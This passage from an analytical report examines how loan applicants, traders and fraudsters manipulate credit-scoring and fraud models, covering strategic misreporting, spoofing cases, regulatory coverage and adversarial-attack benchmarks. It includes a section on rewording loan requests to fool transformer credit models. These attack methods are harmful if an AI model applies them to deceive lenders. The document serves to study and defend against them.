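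Rajan and colleagues found this pattern. A model fitted to a period when lenders sold few loans underpredicted defaults when they sold many, and the errors were largest for borrowers about whom the unreported facts mattered most. They describe it as a case of the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that a statistical relationship can change when people's incentives do. Nobody altered an input, so this isn't a perturbation, and testing the model on altered records would not have revealed the problem.

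It is less clear how much lenders' incentives contributed to the wider failure of default models. A model that An and colleagues (2012) fitted to subprime loans made in 2003 underpredicted defaults on loans made in 2006 by roughly 40%. Falling house prices may explain some of that gap. Default models have also failed when private firms were packaging almost no mortgages for investors, so lenders' incentives can't be the only cause.

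### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study this kind of response as strategic classification. A decision-maker announces a rule, and each person changes their inputs if the benefit outweighs the expense and effort.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who reports at least $5,000 in savings. The loan is worth $300 to each applicant, and every $1,000 of exaggeration costs them $100 in effort and risk. Applicants will exaggerate by up to $3,000, so everyone with at least $2,000 gets a loan. If the lender expects this, it can raise the minimum to $8,000, so that only people who really have at least $5,000 are approved. But an applicant with $6,000 now has to lie to get a loan they deserve. If lying costs some applicants $300 per $1,000, they need $7,000 in real savings, so the higher minimum also favours people who lie easily.

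The example assumes that the exaggeration is false. If applicants actually saved more, they might also become safer borrowers. The lender in the first section, which earns $500 on a repaid loan and loses $4,500 on a default, gains or loses accordingly. Take an applicant with a PD of 12% who gets it down to 9% on paper:

| | Apparent PD | Actual PD | Exposure change | Lender's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
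| False change | 9% | 12% | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Real change | 9% | 9% | +$10,000 | +$50 |

Exposure alone doesn't separate the two cases, and neither does checking whether the record is accurate. For example, an applicant who borrows $3,000 from a relative and leaves it in a savings account for a month has a genuine bank statement but the same chance of default as before.

An input's usefulness to a lender also depends on the cost of changing it. In a simple version of the theory, an applicant who raises an input by Δ gains βΔ, where β is the input's weight in the score, and bears a cost of cΔ²/2, so the best choice is Δ = β/c. With a weight of 3, an applicant would raise an input that is easy to change (c = 1) by 3 units, and one that is hard to change (c = 30) by only 0.1. If everyone had the same costs, all scores would rise by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same, so a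 lender that adjusted its cut-off would suffer little harm. The lender is harmed when costs differ, because if one applicant can raise an input by 3 units and another can't raise it at all, the score partly measures how well each applicant can game it.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran a field experiment in Kenya, where some lenders score people on how they use their phones. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use, and the researchers paid them according to how an algorithm classified it. People changed their behaviour when doing so earned them more money. The researchers used these responses to estimate how costly each behaviour was to change, then built rules that took those costs into account. These rules performed better than standard machine learning rules when participants knew how the rules worked.

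The experiment is unusual because the researchers set the incentives themselves and could observe how the inputs changed. Participants earned a reward but had no loan to repay and faced no risk of prosecution, so the experiment is limited as evidence about credit and can't show how gaming affects defaults.

### Orders that traders meant to cancel

In financial markets, the clearest field evidence comes from spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can trade against them. Many trading programs look at the balance between waiting buy and sell orders, often measured as

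(B − S) / (B + S)

where B is the number of contracts that traders are offering to buy and S the number they are offering to sell. With 100 on each side, the balance is zero. A spoofer who wants to sell 10 contracts at a slightly higher price adds orders to buy 300, and the balance jumps to 300/500, or 0.6. Other traders take this as a sign that the price will rise and buy the 10 contracts. The spoofer then cancels the 300. Each round may earn very little, but a computer can repeat it thousands of times.

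In July 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, ordered the trader Michael Coscia and the firm Panther Energy Trading to give up $1.4 million in profits and pay a penalty of the same size. They had used a program to place orders that they intended to cancel before they were filled, in 18 futures contracts over about ten weeks in 2011.

A much larger case followed in September 2020, when the CFTC ordered JPMorgan to pay $920.2 million. Its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in precious metals and US Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016. The total included $172.0 million in gains that the bank had to give up and $311.7 million in restitution for others' losses. The rest was a penalty. These amounts come from a settlement, so they support only a rough estimate that other traders lost about $1.80 for every dollar the bank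 gained.

The figures also don't show how much of the loss came from models responding to altered inputs and how much came from people being deceived. Experiments with simulated traders can separate the two, but only for the trading programs the researchers build.

### Forged documents and AI

Evidence about AI-made documents is recent, and there is much less of it. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned banks about AI-generated media, including fake identity documents. Banks had reported more suspected use of such material since 2023. The rise may partly reflect banks looking harder, and the warning didn't give a figure for the losses.

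According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Jessica Rusu of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that financial crime costs the country roughly £15 billion a year. That total is of little use for estimating the cost of altered inputs, because it covers far more than false loan applications and doesn't isolate the part that involves AI.

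AI will probably still matter because it makes forgery cheaper. In the savings example, suppose the cost of each $1,000 of exaggeration falls from $100 to $20. An applicant willing to spend $300 can now exaggerate by $15,000, so someone with no savings can clear the $8,000 bar. To keep out people with less than $5,000, the lender would have to demand $20,000, and hardly any honest applicant would qualify. The lender would then do better to get the balance directly from the applicant's bank than to keep adjusting the rule.

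People can also falsify data on a large scale without AI. In December 2025, US prosecutors charged executives of Tricolor, a bankrupt car dealer and lender, with fraud. They alleged that the company had pledged the same car loans to more than one bank and altered loan data to make ineligible loans appear to qualify as collateral. JPMorgan alone had written off $170 million on its lending to Tricolor. The altered entries determined how much the banks would lend, so if the allegations are true, this perturbation directly affected the banks' exposure.

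### What the field data miss

Each of these methods detects only one kind of misreporting. Garmaise's comparison detects people who report a figure just above a round number but misses someone who changes $60,000 to $87,000. Piskorski and colleagues could find only false entries that a second record contradicted, so their 7–14% omits misreporting such as inflated incomes and is better read as a minimum for misreporting of all kinds.

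Loan records also leave out applicants who lied and were refused, so it is impossible to say how often lying succeeds. Fraud filters have a related problem, because a fraudulent payment that nobody reports is recorded as legitimate. The developer then trains and tests the next filter on data that count the missed fraud as a correct decision.

A lender could learn more from a random audit. If it fully verified 1,000 randomly chosen loans and found false information in 30, it could estimate a rate of 3%, plus or minus about one percentage point. The audit would still miss forgeries good enough to pass a full check, but the estimate wouldn't depend on which loans had already looked suspicious or defaulted.

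None of the mortgage or spoofing cases described here involved someone using an optimisation method such as PGD against a model. This is weak evidence that nobody does it, because a person who spread small changes over many inputs would leave no cluster of values above a round number, and each change might be too small to detect by checking a second record. A mortgage broker who submits hundreds of applications and sees every decision has the access that a black-box attack needs, and can learn a good deal about where the cut-offs are without knowing any machine learning. Laboratory attacks on credit models can show what such a person could achieve, but they don't measure how many people try.

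### Credit loss or fraud loss?

When a borrower defaults on a loan obtained with a false application, the bank has to decide whether the loss is a credit loss or an operational one. Under the Basel Committee's rules, it seems to be both. Credit risk covers borrowers who don't repay. Operational risk covers losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events, and external fraud is one of its standard categories.

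To avoid counting a loss twice, the Committee has banks leave it out of the operational loss data they use for capital if it is already in their credit-risk capital calculation, and include it otherwise. As a result, a bank's operational fraud figures can omit much of the money it lost to dishonest borrowers. JPMorgan's Tricolor write-off, for instance, appeared among its credit losses.

The 50 altered applications in the previous section would probably not appear in the fraud record. They added $75,000 to true expected loss, but the bank would see this as about a dozen separate defaults of $6,000 each. Even if the bank classed them as fraud, each would fall below €20,000, the minimum at which the Basel rules require a bank to count an operational loss, unless the bank linked them as a single event.

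Trading losses follow a different rule, under which operational losses connected with market risk count as operational. But if a trader buys at a price that a spoofer has pushed up, the loss is usually recorded as an ordinary trading loss, not fraud. The firm that did the spoofing is more likely to report an operational loss, because legal penalties count as operational losses.

Past operational losses can also raise the capital a bank must hold, through a multiplier in the Basel formula. Supervisors may fix the multiplier at 1, as the EU has done, in which case a bank's fraud history does not affect this part of its capital requirement.

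### What supervisors require

Three sets of rules bear directly on models whose inputs someone might alter. Their position in December 2026 is as follows.

| | Status | Main coverage | Deliberately altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance | Issued 17 April 2026; not enforceable | Statistical models, mostly at banks with over $30 billion in assets | Not mentioned |
| UK model-risk principles | In effect since 17 May 2024 | Models at firms with approval to calculate capital using their own models | Not mentioned |
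| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness | Named explicitly |

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in 2026 jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and another US bank regulator, replaced guidance from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. Banks won't face supervisory criticism merely for not following the new guidance, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

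The agencies recommend checking the quality of a model's inputs and comparing its predictions with what later happened. Both could reveal manipulation, but the comparison is slow. The guidance also leaves out simple fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so it might not cover a requirement to have $5,000 in savings, even though such rules are the easiest to game.

The guidance also doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. That request was still being planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

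In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) goes further on fixed rules. If such a rule is complex and materially affects business decisions, the PRA expects firms to consider treating it like a model. The PRA also asks for sensitivity analysis, which means checking how the output changes over a range of inputs. A bank could meet this by running an attack such as PGD, but it isn't required to. If it varied one input at a time, it could miss the effect in the first section, where 44 changes, each harmless on its own, together got a loan approved.

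The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* made only small changes to the principles. It clarified that following them isn't a condition for approval to use an internal model, and that newly approved firms have 12 months to comply. The FCA, which supervises how firms treat customers, published examples of good AI practice in October 2026. It proposed no new rules, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. However, Legal 500 reports that the FCA confirmed its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. These reports could provide some of the missing data on attempted manipulation, depending on what counts as a near-miss.

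The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is the only one of the three that addresses adversarial examples by name. The text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. A separate paragraph of the article covers errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly separates adversarial causes of unexpected outputs from natural ones, such as a shift in the population.

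It is unclear whether this duty covers an applicant who lies. The lender invited the application, so the applicant is arguably authorised to submit inputs, and a false income figure may exploit weak checking rather than a flaw in the model. But an income figure chosen to get past the cut-off fits the description of an input designed to cause a mistake. The article sets no budget for the attacks a system must withstand and no limit on the resulting loss. Developers must declare accuracy levels, but the earlier examples showed that these can look fine while exposure rises. The Commission is supposed to encourage better benchmarks.

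The coverage also has gaps. As quoted in Glacis' *Annex III Classification*, the high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. That entry therefore doesn't cover payment fraud filters, which face attackers every day, or models that score companies.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the start date for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were late. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old scorecard without ever coming under Article 15, though this may depend largely on whether refitting it to new data counts as a significant change.

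## Which inputs can an applicant change, and how far do credit decisions move?

A lender that uses logistic regression can work out the worst case exactly, without running an attack. Because the log-odds of default are a weighted sum of the inputs, a change to one input moves them by its weight times the size of the change, whatever the other inputs are. An applicant who can move each changeable input by at most ε does best by moving all of them the full distance, each in the direction that lowers the risk:

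largest fall in log-odds = ε × Σ |wᵢ|

The sum covers only the inputs the applicant can change, so a fixed input adds nothing to it, however large its weight. If the inputs are standardised (measured in standard deviations from their averages), ε = 0.1 allows a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in each.

Suppose the weights on the changeable inputs add up to 4, ignoring their signs. A PD of 25% means the odds of default are 1 to 3, and the 10% cut-off means odds of 1 to 9. To get approved, an applicant with a 25% PD has to cut those odds to a third, which lowers the log-odds by ln 3, or 1.10. That takes an ε of 1.10 / 4, or about 0.27. The 50 attackers in the earlier example, who got their PD down to 8%, would have needed an ε of about 0.34.

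The dollar value of ε depends on how much applicants vary. In the 396,030 LendingClub loans that Niewzwaag and colleagues used, annual income had a mean of $74,200 and a standard deviation of $61,600. If the changeable inputs were income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance and the share of credit limits in use, an ε of 0.27 would mean claiming $17,000 more income, a debt-to-income ratio 5 points lower, $5,700 less card debt and a share of credit limits in use 7 points lower, all at once. A sum of 4 over four inputs probably overstates how easily an applicant can change the decision, because a change of one standard deviation in a typical input would multiply or divide the odds of default by 2.7. With a sum of 1, the applicant would have to overstate income by $68,000 and change the other three inputs in proportion.

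The formula also gives the largest possible exposure change. With ε = 0.1 and a sum of 4, the log-odds can fall by 0.4, which is enough to get anyone with a PD of up to 14.2% approved. No attack within the budget can therefore raise the lender's exposure by more than the total requested by refused applicants with PDs between 10% and 14.2%. For the lender with 1,000 applications, that total is zero because every refused applicant has a PD of 25%. The maximum increase stays at zero until ε reaches 0.275, then jumps to $2.0 million. Most lenders would see a more gradual rise, but if a lender has many applicants with PDs just above its cut-off, even small false changes to their inputs could raise its exposure substantially.

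*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) makes a similar calculation to study fairness. It defines a refused applicant's "effort" as the smallest weighted change that would get them approved, and gives exact formulas for logistic regression. The weights could be dollar costs, which would make effort a sum of money. On mortgage data, refused women needed more effort than refused men even when the model passed standard fairness tests. Retraining the model to even out the effort cut the gap by more than half, with modest changes to its predictions. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the applicant's change is real, so an applicant who needs only a small improvement to get approved could also get approved by misreporting their information by that small amount.

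### Which altered records could exist?

Early work paid little attention to which changes an applicant could make. Sarkar and colleagues, in what they believed was the first study of attacks on deep learning in financial services, let their attacks alter all 44 continuous inputs, including the FICO score, which applicants don't supply themselves. Changing each input by an average of 1.3% gave 95% of applications the wrong grade. In their illustrated example, changes of up to 4% in three inputs moved an applicant from grade A to grade B, a worse result for the applicant because B loans cost more.

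They also tried an attack closer to ordinary cheating. They looked for the single input that changed the most grades when raised or lowered by a fixed percentage, which was the loan-to-income ratio, and altered only that. The attack did quite well without using any gradients, and an applicant could carry it out by rounding up their income.

A feasible perturbation changes only inputs the attacker controls and produces a record that could be genuine. Applicants can usually choose the loan amount, purpose and term, and they state their own income. They can't edit a credit bureau's record of past defaults or a platform's internal risk score. They can change some other inputs indirectly. For example, a card balance normally comes from the bureau, but a borrower can lower it for a month by moving the debt to a relative.

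Categorical inputs, such as the purpose of a loan, need their own rule. A model usually stores the purpose as a row of zeros with a single 1, so a car loan might be (1, 0, 0) and a medical loan (0, 1, 0). FGSM changes every number by a small amount and could produce (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which doesn't match any purpose an applicant can enter on the form.

Other inputs have to agree with one another. The monthly instalment on a loan follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

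instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

The monthly instalment on a $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months is $332.14. If an attacker lowers the amount to $9,000 but doesn't change the rate or term, the instalment must change to $298.93. Any other figure is a sign that someone has tampered with the record, and a simple check will catch it.

Links between inputs can also help the attacker. Suppose income has a weight of −0.5 and the debt-to-income ratio a weight of +0.5, and raising income by one standard deviation lowers the ratio by 0.4 standard deviations. An applicant who overstates income by ε standard deviations then lowers the log-odds by 0.5ε directly and by 0.2ε through the ratio, for a total of 0.7ε. A test that held the ratio fixed because the lender computes it would measure only 0.5ε, and one that let both inputs move independently by up to ε would measure 1.0ε. Fang and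 colleagues account for these effects with a causal model, which follows a change in one input through to the others.

Researchers often skip or simplify these rules, according to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review. It cites work in which up to 99% of generated records broke at least one rule.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found that attacks that ignore the rules for valid records do less damage than attacks that follow them, so testing with them can make a model look more robust than it is. If the lender's checks reject invalid records, an attack that produces mostly invalid records fails. Among models without adversarial training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to robustness to attacks that followed them.

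Their own attack combines a gradient search that corrects rule violations with an evolutionary search that tries many variations and keeps the best. On LendingClub data with 28 inputs and nine rules, five neural network designs scored between 66.4% and 69.5% on unaltered records. Under attack, four of them fell below 8%, including one that fell to zero, while the fifth still scored 53.6%. The fifth had the lowest score on unaltered records, so a lender relying on ordinary tests would have been likely to choose another design. Adversarial training raised the score under attack of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, from 7.9% to 70.3%, but it made two of the other designs perform badly even on unaltered records.

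Simonetto and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but they seem to be the share of bad loans that a model catches. One of the ruined models scored 0.0%, whereas if the figure covered all loans, a model that gave everyone the same answer would score at least 20%, because about 80% of the loans belong to one class and 20% to the other.

### An attack that repairs its own records

*FraudBench* (an unrelated paper has the same name) measures how much it matters when the tester applies the rules. It uses four public datasets: Lending Club loans, IEEE-CIS online card payments, Sparkov simulated card payments, and a set of real card payments with anonymised inputs. Outsiders cannot tell what a valid record looks like in the anonymised set, so it serves as a control.

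*FraudBench* runs a version of PGD under three protocols, with ε = 0.1 and ten steps. The first applies no rules. The second runs the same attack and then filters out the records that break a rule. The third repairs the record after every step, for example by recomputing the instalment, and continues the search from the repaired version. *FraudBench* runs this third protocol twice, once with every input open to change and once with only the inputs an attacker could plausibly influence.

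The table gives the average number of feasible flips over three runs. A flip is a decision that changes in either direction, and a feasible flip is one on a valid record.

| Data | Approximate test records | Filter afterwards | Repair at each step | Repair, changeable inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 26,800 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 11,800 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 25,900 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

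With the same model and the same ε, the repaired attack changed more than a tenth of all decisions. A lender that relied on filtering would have concluded that its loan model was almost impossible to fool. The filtered result mostly reflected a flaw in the first attack, which changed the loan amount and the instalment separately and so hardly ever satisfied the formula.

The attack limited to inputs an applicant can change scored higher on the loans than the less restricted attack, which produced feasible flips only 73.2% of the time. The rest of its flips broke rules that the repair step didn't cover. Counting those, the less restricted attack made about 2,830 flips, nearly the same number as the restricted one. The restriction therefore made little difference to the total number of flips, which suggests that this model relied heavily on things borrowers choose or report themselves.

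The 2,832 flips include changes from approval to refusal, so they don't measure how many bad loans were approved. The attack also uses each borrower's true outcome to choose which way to push the decision. It reduced the area under the precision-recall curve to 0.105. When a fifth of borrowers default, a random ranking scores about 0.20 and an exactly reversed one about 0.11, so the attack almost completely reversed the ranking. Real applicants could hardly do the same, because they don't know for certain whether they will default. Some flips may not require the applicant to lie, because *FraudBench* treats the loan amount as changeable. Someone who asks for $9,000 instead of $10,000 gets $9,000, which reduces the lender's exposure.

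On IEEE-CIS, repairing the categories produced 93.7 feasible flips, but only 4.3 remained when the attacker could change only plausible inputs. The precision-recall score was then 0.412, close to the 0.433 without an attack. The attacker could not change most of what that model relied on. On the simulated payments, the unrestricted attack cut the score from 0.626 to 0.005, but all of its flips were on invalid records. The attack limited to changeable inputs lowered the score only to 0.501.

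Even these figures may understate the risk. With a limit of 0.1, an attack can lower the 1 that marks a category only to 0.9 and raise the zeros only to 0.1. The repair step then sets the largest number to 1, which always restores the original category. If the benchmark applied the limit to categories, as its description implies, its repaired attacks on payments never changed a category, although a fraudster can buy a different kind of product or use a different card.

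*FraudBench* also compares a neural network, an average of several models, and XGBoost, a method common in fraud detection that combines many decision trees. Tree models have no gradient for an attack to follow, so this comparison uses a black-box attack. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network scored highest under the unrestricted attack (0.109) and XGBoost lowest (0.037). After filtering, XGBoost scored highest (0.548) and the neural network lowest (0.432). On the Lending Club loans, the averaged model ranked first instead of XGBoost.

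*FraudBench* concludes that the choice of protocol can change which model a firm should pick. That is probably true, but the filtered scores look very much like scores on unaltered records. Practically none of the records altered by the gradient attack on IEEE-CIS were valid, yet the filtered score was 0.433, the same as without an attack. The benchmark seems to have restored the original record wherever the altered one was invalid. If so, the reversal mainly shows that the best model on unaltered records did worst against an attacker who ignores the rules. *FraudBench* didn't run a repaired version of the black-box attack, so nobody knows how the three models would rank against an attacker who follows the rules.

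Adversarial training was the most effective of the defences tested. Against repaired attacks on changeable inputs, it raised the neural network's score from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on the simulated payments. Another defence, which moved any value more than three standard deviations from the average closer to it, made no difference on the loans. This is expected, because a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation rarely takes a value outside that range.

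### What altered applications do to lending

Niewzwaag and colleagues tried four attacks on logistic regression, neural network and transformer credit models. Two were FGSM and PGD. The third, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that moves a record across the cut-off. The fourth, salt-and-pepper noise, sets a tenth of the values to their minimum or maximum. The attacks could change income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance and credit utilization. The noise could also change the loan's purpose or the applicant's zip code.

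In the main results, FGSM and PGD had the same effect, as expected on a logistic model. Each cut the logistic regression's AUROC from 0.904 to 0.862. The table below averages all the validation runs, so its AUROC figures differ slightly from these. Each run had about 62,600 test loans.

| Attack on logistic regression | AUROC | Predicted defaults | Change in lending at the mean loan |
|---|---|---|---|
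| None | 0.905 | 17,232 | – |
| FGSM or PGD | 0.864 | 15,947 | +$18 million |
| DeepFool | 0.872 | 14,829 | +$34 million |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.862 | 18,696 | −$21 million |

The last column is only an illustration. Niewzwaag and colleagues stop at the number of predicted defaults, whereas Baviskar also estimates expected loss and value at risk. The column assumes that the lender refuses every predicted default, approves everyone else, and lends the mean amount of $14,114 each time. Under these assumptions, FGSM leads to 1,285 more approvals and $18 million more lending, about 3% more than without the attack.

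AUROC is a poor guide to these amounts. DeepFool lowered AUROC less than FGSM did but added nearly twice as much lending. It moves a record just far enough to cross the approval threshold, which is all a dishonest applicant needs. FGSM moves every targeted record by the same amount, and many are still rejected. Salt-and-pepper noise lowered AUROC about as much as FGSM did but reduced lending.

All 1,285 extra approvals went to borrowers who later defaulted. The detailed results show this, since the share of good borrowers approved was 84.3% both before and after the attack, while the share of defaulters caught fell from 75.6% to 65.2%. Niewzwaag and colleagues evidently altered only the defaulters' records.

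The model also rejected about 7,900 applicants who would have repaid, and they had just as much reason to improve their figures. If the attack had worked for the same proportion of them as for the rejected defaulters, about 14%, it would have added another 1,080 loans and $15 million. The lender's exposure would have risen by $33 million instead of $18 million, but nearly half the new borrowers would have repaid.

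The size of the attack in Niewzwaag and colleagues' paper is hard to judge. They also set ε to 0.1, but as a fraction of each input's range, whereas *FraudBench* measures ε in standard deviations. A tenth of a standard deviation of income in these loans is about $6,200. The highest income in the raw data was $8.7 million, so a tenth of the full range would be $870,000, but they removed implausible values before setting the scale, and the paper doesn't give the remaining range. If the highest remaining income was $250,000, the attack could have added $25,000, a third of the average income. Simonetto and colleagues limit the overall distance between the original and altered inputs instead of the change in each input, which is stricter for the same ε. On a logistic model with four weights of 1, their limit allows the log-odds to shift by 2ε instead of 4ε.

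The experiment is probably too permissive about some changes and too strict about others. It lets income and the debt-to-income ratio change independently, so an altered record can be inconsistent. It also holds the interest rate and LendingClub's grade fixed because applicants don't set them. But a platform calculates the grade from the application, so a false income could also improve the grade.

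### Models that scored higher under attack

Niewzwaag and colleagues found that, after adversarial training on FGSM records, the transformer and the logistic regression both predicted better on attacked applications than on honest ones. The transformer had an AUROC of 0.901 on honest applications and 0.980 on attacked ones, and the logistic regression had 0.898 and 0.947. This is surprising and needs an explanation, because an attack is supposed to make prediction harder.

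The most likely explanation is that the alteration revealed which borrowers had defaulted. Only defaulters' records had been altered, all by a similar amount in a similar direction, so a model that learned to recognise the alteration had also learned to recognise defaulters. Image researchers call this problem label leaking. Niewzwaag and colleagues give a milder version of this explanation, writing that the trained model learns to recognise the shift.

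The other results support this explanation. Salt-and-pepper noise altered good and bad borrowers' records alike, so it revealed nothing about who would default, and models trained on it gained no such advantage. The logistic regression trained on this noise scored 0.903 on honest records and 0.863 on noisy ones. DeepFool changes each record by a different amount, so the pattern it leaves is harder to detect. Training on DeepFool records produced a score of only 0.904 on such records, compared with 0.901 on honest ones.

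A second problem is that the altered records used to test the FGSM-trained logistic regression must have come from an attack on some other model, presumably the one without adversarial training. The logistic regression caught 71.0% of defaulters on unaltered records and 86.8% on altered ones. An attack computed against it to make defaulters look safe could only have lowered their PDs, so it could not have increased the share caught.

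So the defended models faced an attack designed for the undefended model. A new attacker could study the retrained model and change the inputs in whichever direction lowered its PD, possibly the opposite one. The same objection applies to the paper's claim that training on DeepFool does harden the model, because the logistic regression trained that way also caught slightly more defaulters under attack than without it. A fair test would recompute the attack for each model and also let good borrowers who were refused alter their records.

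As a side effect, retraining changed the neural network's decisions on unaltered applications. Its predicted defaults fell from 17,688 to 15,201, although its AUROC fell only from 0.903 to 0.899. At the mean loan size, that is $35 million more lending without any attack, compared with the $15 million FGSM added when the researchers used it on the original network. About a quarter of the extra borrowers would default. A lender would probably reset its cut-off after retraining, but it would first have to notice the change, and it couldn't do that from AUROC.

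Straus, Andreev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining to defend*, try to avoid such drawbacks by using two models, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. Their system uses SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it, to spot records that look altered and send them to the adversarially trained model. On unaltered records, the system's AUROC was 0.0541 higher than with adversarial training alone, with the same robustness under attack. The detection step is the weak point, because someone who knows how it works has a reason to look for a change that fools the ordinary model without being detected, and a detector trained on one attack may miss the next.

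*Graph neural networks for credit default prediction* also finds that adversarial training helps against FGSM and PGD attacks without harming results on unaltered records. Its models link each borrower to others with similar inputs, so a false income could also change which borrowers the applicant is linked to, and perhaps affect the scores of people who altered nothing.

### Does the zip code give away the outcome?

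Niewzwaag and colleagues' models perform suspiciously well even without an attack. Their logistic regression identified 75.6% of defaults, and 54.1% of its default predictions were correct. Those figures normally imply an area under the precision-recall curve above 0.4. *FraudBench*'s undefended neural network scored 0.308 on a smaller sample of Lending Club loans with a similar default rate.

Most of the numerical inputs correlated only weakly with default, so much of the extra predictive power probably came from a categorical input. The zip code is the most likely source. Niewzwaag and colleagues also repeated the study on loans from Prosper, another US lending platform, where they had the borrower's state instead of a zip code, and the AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.71.

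This evidence doesn't prove a leak, because Prosper's data differ in other ways and include far fewer loans. A table of default rates by zip code would nearly settle the question. If some zip codes contained only defaulters and others only borrowers who did not default, the field would be an artefact of the dataset and useless for predicting real defaults. Retraining the models without the field would be another easy check. The paper reports neither, although it gives default rates by length of employment.

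A leak would make the attacks look weaker than they are. If a field that FGSM can't alter nearly determines the model's prediction, false income figures can't change that prediction much. The Prosper results fit this explanation. FGSM cut the neural network's AUROC from 0.698 to 0.588 on that dataset, removing more than half of its advantage over guessing. On the LendingClub data, the same attack removed less than a tenth of the network's advantage. The logistic regression results fit less well, because AUROC fell by about 0.04 on both datasets. For a lender whose data contain no such field, the Prosper figures are probably the better guide.

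### The wording of a loan request

Some platforms let borrowers explain in their own words why they want a loan, and a model can use the text to predict default. A numerical limit on changes to this text is hard to define because a sentence has no standard deviation, so researchers usually require the meaning to stay the same instead. Applicants can easily make such changes, since they control every word and any ordinary sentence is a valid entry. For example, "I want to pay off my credit cards" and "I would like to clear my card balances" mean the same thing, and a lender has no grounds for objecting to either.

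Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, show that small, neutral changes in wording can substantially alter a transformer's output on peer-to-peer loans, often causing the lender to misprice them. Suppose a borrower's actual probability of default (PD) is 8%, the wording makes it look like 5%, and the lender loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults. The lender then charges about $180 too little to cover its expected loss. Its exposure doesn't change if it would have approved the loan anyway. A borrower who has never thought about how the model works can also be overcharged by $180 if their wording makes the PD look like 11%.

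Schwab and Kriebel's economic analysis finds that more robust models reduce mispricing and improve outcomes for all parties. This is plausible for lenders and borrowers as groups, but it can't be true of every individual, because a borrower whose wording happened to lower their rate would pay more under a more robust model.

They tested two remedies, adversarial training and topic modelling. Adversarial training made the models more robust without making their predictions worse. Topic modelling replaces the text with a summary of the subjects it mentions, so both sentences about credit cards would probably be labelled as debt repayment. This gave a more stable representation of what borrowers had written. It wouldn't stop an applicant from lying about the subject, for example by describing a gambling debt as a home repair, but a lender can check that claim by asking for the builder's invoice.

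## What happens to expected loss, value at risk and expected shortfall under attack?

Two papers published in December 2025 by Samruddhi Baviskar, an independent researcher, calculate expected loss, value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) on altered inputs, which most experiments on attacked credit models do not. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* tests attacks on a small neural network trained on an unnamed credit-default dataset. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility* tests attacks on models of LendingClub loans from calm and turbulent markets. Expected loss rises in both papers, but both calculate it from the default probabilities that the model gives to the altered records. The rise is therefore in reported loss, and true loss may have moved quite differently.

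### A 5% rise in expected loss

The attacks on the neural network used FGSM and PGD with ε = 0.05. They kept each input within its own valid range but did not enforce most of the rules that link inputs. Monetary amounts are in "notional units", and VaR and ES are at the 95% level.

| | Original inputs | FGSM | PGD | Change under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.658 | −0.078 |
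| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,833 | 15,841 | +5.1% |
| VaR | 37,376 | 37,912 | 38,141 | +2.0% |
| ES | 53,814 | 54,029 | 54,192 | +0.7% |

Baviskar describes this as heightened tail risk, but the increase gets smaller further into the tail. Banks hold capital against the gap between VaR and expected loss, which was 22,305 before the attack and 22,300 after it. On these figures, a bank that set its capital this way would not have needed more capital.

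Expected loss probably rose because PGD was untargeted. It pushed each prediction away from the true outcome, and most borrowers repay, so most PDs rose. Suppose a logistic model gives 100 borrowers a PD of 20% each, and 20 of them will default. An attack that can move the log-odds by 0.3 raises the PD of the 80 good borrowers to 25.2% and lowers the PD of the 20 defaulters to 15.6%. The average PD rises to 23.3%, so reported expected loss rises by 17%, although the same 20 people default. If only the 20 defaulters had altered their records, the average PD would have fallen to 19.1%, and the portfolio would have looked safer.

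When Niewzwaag and colleagues attacked data on real loans, predicted defaults fell under targeted attacks and rose under random noise. Whether reported loss rises or falls is therefore better evidence of who altered their records, and in which direction, than of the money at risk.

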